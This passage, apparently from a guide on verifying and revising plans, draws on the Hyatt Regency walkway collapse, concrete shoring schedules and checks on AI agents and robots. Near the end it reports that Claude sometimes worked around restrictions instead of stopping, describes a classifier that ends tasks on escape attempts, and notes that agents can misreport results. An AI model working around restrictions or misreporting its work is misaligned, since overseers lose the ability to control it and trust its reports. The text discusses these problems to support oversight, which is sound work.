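| Part | Load with one rod | Load with two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod from roof to fourth floor | 2P | 2P |
| Fourth-floor connection | P | 2P |
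| Rod from fourth to second floor | P | P |
| Second-floor connection | P | P |

The change affected one of the four loads, the one at the connection that failed, so a reviewer who recalculated only the rods would have found no difference.

The building code's safety margin meant that a connection should withstand at least 1.67 times its design load before breaking. Marshall and colleagues built copies of the beams and loaded them until they failed:

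| Fourth-floor connection | Original design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20,300 lb | 40,700 lb |
| Capacity expected under the code | 33,900 lb | 68,000 lb |
| Capacity estimated from tests | 20,500 lb | 18,600 lb |
| Share of expected capacity | 60% | 27% |

The original design therefore also broke the code, and the city should not have approved it. But that design would have held that evening's crowd. In the walkways as built, their own weight put about 17,800 pounds on each fourth-floor connection, which left capacity for roughly 800 pounds of people, or about five adults. With people on the walkways watching the dancers, the load on a connection reached up to 21,400 pounds.

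### How the change passed review

The fabricator testified that it had telephoned the engineering firm for approval, but the firm denied receiving the call. Bernhardt (2016), in *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, reports that the firm's project manager approved the change conditionally and asked for a formal request, which the fabricator never submitted.

The paperwork is less disputed. On 16 February 1979, the engineering firm received 42 shop drawings, the fabricator's detailed instructions for making the parts. They included the two-rod version, and the firm returned them ten days later with its review stamp. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) uses a 1988 court opinion to describe the review behind the stamp. A technician had checked sizes and materials, although the firm's own policy required a fuller review of connections that had no backup. The engineer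 in charge had vouched for the change without doing the work he later admitted was needed to confirm it.

He probably had no earlier calculation to revisit. He testified that he had expected the fabricator to design the connection, but his drawings gave no loads for it, and the fabricator assumed that the engineers had already designed it.

The firm had another chance in October 1979, when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction. It promised to check all the steel connections in the structure, and then assured the owner that the whole lobby was safe.

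### Which checks a change reopens

A change to an approved plan should reopen every check whose result depends on what changed. Finding those checks is harder than comparing two drawings, as the Hyatt case shows. The fourth-floor beam, nut and washer stayed the same, so a program that recorded only their dimensions as inputs to the strength check would have kept the old approval. The program also needed to record the load and its dependence on everything hanging from the beam.

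A team can automate much of this:

1. Give each approved file a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and write that code into the approval.
2. For each check, record every value it used, including loads, materials and results from other checks.
3. When someone changes the plan, cancel each check that used a changed value, then each check that relied on a cancelled one.
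4. Repeat the cancelled checks and issue a new approval before work resumes.

The third step misses any dependency that nobody recorded, so repeating every check is still the safest course when it takes only minutes.

Changes that make a plan safer in one respect also require reopening any checks they affect. During the Hyatt's design review, the city and the architects agreed to enclose the walkways' steel in plasterboard to protect it from fire. The plasterboard added weight, so the strength check should have been reopened. Marshall and colleagues could not obtain the original structural calculations, so it is unclear whether anyone had allowed for the extra weight.

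Bernhardt advises putting even seemingly insignificant changes through a process that makes people look at them. The American Society of Civil Engineers wants contracts to state who approves shop drawings, and it recommends independent peer review (ASCE, 2011). An AI agent that revises its plan as it works could make hundreds of such changes a day. No engineer can review them all by hand, which is a good reason to cancel approvals automatically.

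### Inspections, hold points and first articles

A *hold point* is a stage that work may not pass until a named person confirms a condition. The Hyatt's specification contained one, since no work could start until the structural engineer had approved the shop drawings for it. The engineer's stamp met this condition, so the work went ahead. The hold point would have helped only if it had required a calculation for the connection.

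Site inspections often compare the work with the drawings, which shows whether the builders followed the plan but not whether the plan is sound. The Hyatt's walkways generally matched the shop drawings, so an inspector who compared the rods with those drawings would have passed them. Marshall and colleagues found that neither workmanship nor materials played a significant role in the collapse.

A qualified engineer might still have noticed the problem on site. The engineering firm asked three times to have a representative there during construction, but the owner did not agree because of the cost. An inspection agency visited in August 1979 and reported that the hanging walkways were inaccessible. Bernhardt notes that the International Building Code, the main American model code, now includes structural inspections of critical components.

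Testing the model itself requires measuring how the real thing behaves. In a *first-article test*, a workshop makes one part, then measures and loads it before making the rest. If one Hyatt connection had been tested in 1979, it would probably have failed at less than half the design load of 40,700 pounds. The connection would probably have failed even if the tester had overlooked the change and applied the old load of 20,300 pounds.

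A tester could hang a 300-newton weight, 1.5 times the working load, from the tip of the aluminium bracket and then remove it. The 5 mm version would stay slightly bent because the stress at the wall would exceed the yield strength, while the 6 mm version would spring back. The test would not show whether a vibrating machine would cause fatigue cracks months later.

### Simulating the room that the robot sees

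A household robot works in surroundings that change every day, so a check against last week's kitchen is of little use. Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026), in *PerceptTwin*, present a system that builds a simulation from the robot's own scan of a room and tries the plan there first:

1. The robot maps the room, recording each object's shape, position, pictures and description.
2. The system finds or generates a 3D model of each object and puts it in place.
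3. A language model uses the descriptions to decide what the robot can do with each object, such as open it or slice it.
4. The simulator runs the plan and reports any action whose preconditions don't hold. A one-armed robot can't open a cooler while it is holding a pepper, for example.
5. Another language model, the judge, compares the room before and after the plan and labels the result correct, incorrect or unsafe.

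The planner can revise its plan for up to five rounds. On five tasks that involved stacking blocks or preparing vegetables, GPT-5's success rate rose from 24% to 88%, GPT-5 Mini's from 8% to 48%, and GPT-5 Nano's from 0% to 12%. These successes were in the simulation, under the same rules that produced the feedback, so the planners may partly have learned how the simulator works. The figures don't show how often a physical robot would succeed.

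The researchers also asked 93 people to predict whether plans would work. People made some predictions after watching a video of the scanned room and others after watching a video of the simulation. The simulation significantly improved accuracy only for plans that couldn't run as written, for which the video could show an error message. It made no significant difference when every action ran and people had to judge whether the result was right.

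The simulation contains only the information in the map. In one test, the researchers labelled a plastic toy as a bomb to see whether the system would catch a dangerous plan. The judge flagged the plan as unsafe, but it relied on the label, so a real bomb labelled as a toy could have passed.

The map can also become outdated while the system builds the simulation, because someone could move an object such as a knife. For a scene of about 30 objects, building the simulation took about five minutes with stock 3D models and about an hour with generated ones.

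Kim and colleagues distinguish between safety measures that check a robot's plan, restrict the movements generated from it, and monitor the robot as it moves. Their review found that verification covers only what the verifier can observe and formalise. They warn that a valid plan can still lead to an unsafe movement, and that an early error may cause no trouble until the robot touches something several steps later. They found limited evidence for measures that act on generated movements, and weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of physical contact. A team that has verified a robot's plan therefore still needs evidence about the robot's movements.

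### When the executor departs from the plan

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had sometimes acted in unintended ways, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Departures from the plan are also why SOTERIA needed its runtime monitor as well as verified plans.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stop condition for the company's own tests. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task seems wise because an agent whose action is only blocked can try another way.

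People often depart from a plan because it doesn't fit what they find. According to a December 1979 entry in the architect's log for the Hyatt, pipes and hangers were in conflict on the fourth-floor walkway. A crew facing such a conflict has to move something, and their choice may affect a check they know nothing about. The plan should specify whom to ask and which work must stop until they have an answer. The answer then counts as a change to the plan, and the checks it affects must be reopened.

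### Carrying out a plan in stages

Carrying out a plan in stages lets the team find an error before the next step makes it worse. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of ending in a state the plan didn't predict. Without checks, there is about a 40% chance that the team misses at least one such surprise. If a check after each step catches nine out of ten surprises, that chance falls to about 5%.

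Reversible steps should come first where the order allows it. For example, an agent that has to delete old orders can do so inside a database *transaction*, a group of changes that the database can undo until the agent makes them final. If the agent expects to delete 12 rows and the command deletes 40,000, the agent can undo the deletion. This check would catch the earlier command that deletes every order despite containing "WHERE".

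After each step, a person or program should confirm by observation that the postcondition holds. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues demonstrate this with travel bookings in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*. A conventional planner sets the order of the bookings, a language-model agent makes each one, and a monitor examines the result. If a booking fails because of an execution error, the agent tries again. But a booking can succeed and still ruin the plan, for instance if the flight lands after the hotel has stopped checking in guests. In that case, the system updates its list of facts and makes a new plan from the actual situation.

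Daneshi and colleagues point out that agents can also misreport the state of the world. Evidence that a postcondition holds should therefore come from a source other than the agent that did the work, such as the airline's booking record. They also suggest making plans that avoid dead ends. For example, a traveller could reserve a refundable hotel room before buying a non-refundable flight.

The team should set the stop conditions before work begins, when nobody is under pressure to finish. Each condition also needs a safe state to stop in, because freezing in place can make things worse, for example when a robot is holding a pan of hot oil over someone's hand.

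### The slab in stages

The invented concrete schedule from the start needs a stage for each thing that the checker assumed:

| Step | Confirm before continuing | If this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pour the third floor and cast test cubes | The cubes are beside the slab, at the same temperature | Don't use the cubes to judge the slab |
| Crush some cubes on day 7 | About 78% of the 28-day strength, as the formula predicts | Recalculate the date for removing the props |
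| Crush more cubes on day 11 | At least 86% | Leave the props in place and test again later |
| Lower the props slightly in one small area | The slab sags no more than the engineer calculated | Tighten the props again |
| Remove the props area by area, reshoring each | The new props are in place and upright | Don't start the next area |
| Pour the fourth floor | No prop sinks or leans during the pour | Stop the pump and clear the floors below |

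The contractor tests cubes on day 7 to check the model. Suppose the weather is cold and the cubes have reached only 60%. The formula gives that strength after three days at 20 °C, so the concrete is hardening at about three-sevenths of the assumed speed. If the weather stays the same, the concrete will need about 25 days to reach the required strength instead of 11. The contractor can replan the following floors around that date, with more than two weeks' notice, but must still crush more cubes before removing the props.

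Lowering a few props is the nearest thing to a reversible trial, but it can't replace the strength test, because a slab can break suddenly around a column without sagging much first. The Skyline Plaza collapse began this way.

The order of the steps matters as much as the tests. If the crew removed every prop before putting new ones in, the slab would be unsupported for part of the day, even though the start and end both look safe. A checker should test these intermediate states as well as the finished one.

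### Where stages don't help

Staging works when problems appear early enough for someone to act. The Hyatt's walkways stayed up through the rest of construction and for about a year after the hotel opened. They would have passed every daily check that they were still hanging, because they had never carried the load the code required. Only a calculation or a test at that load could have exposed the weakness.

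Some plans also depend on a single irreversible act, such as firing a demolition charge or sending out a confidential file. The team can't carry out part of the act first and observe the result, and checking the postcondition can only detect damage after it is done. The team can rehearse on a copy, as chip designers do when they load a design onto a reconfigurable chip before sending it for manufacture, but the copy is another model and can differ from the real thing. The last useful hold point is immediately before the act. Whoever gives permission there should see which assumptions could not be tested, and should be free to refuse.
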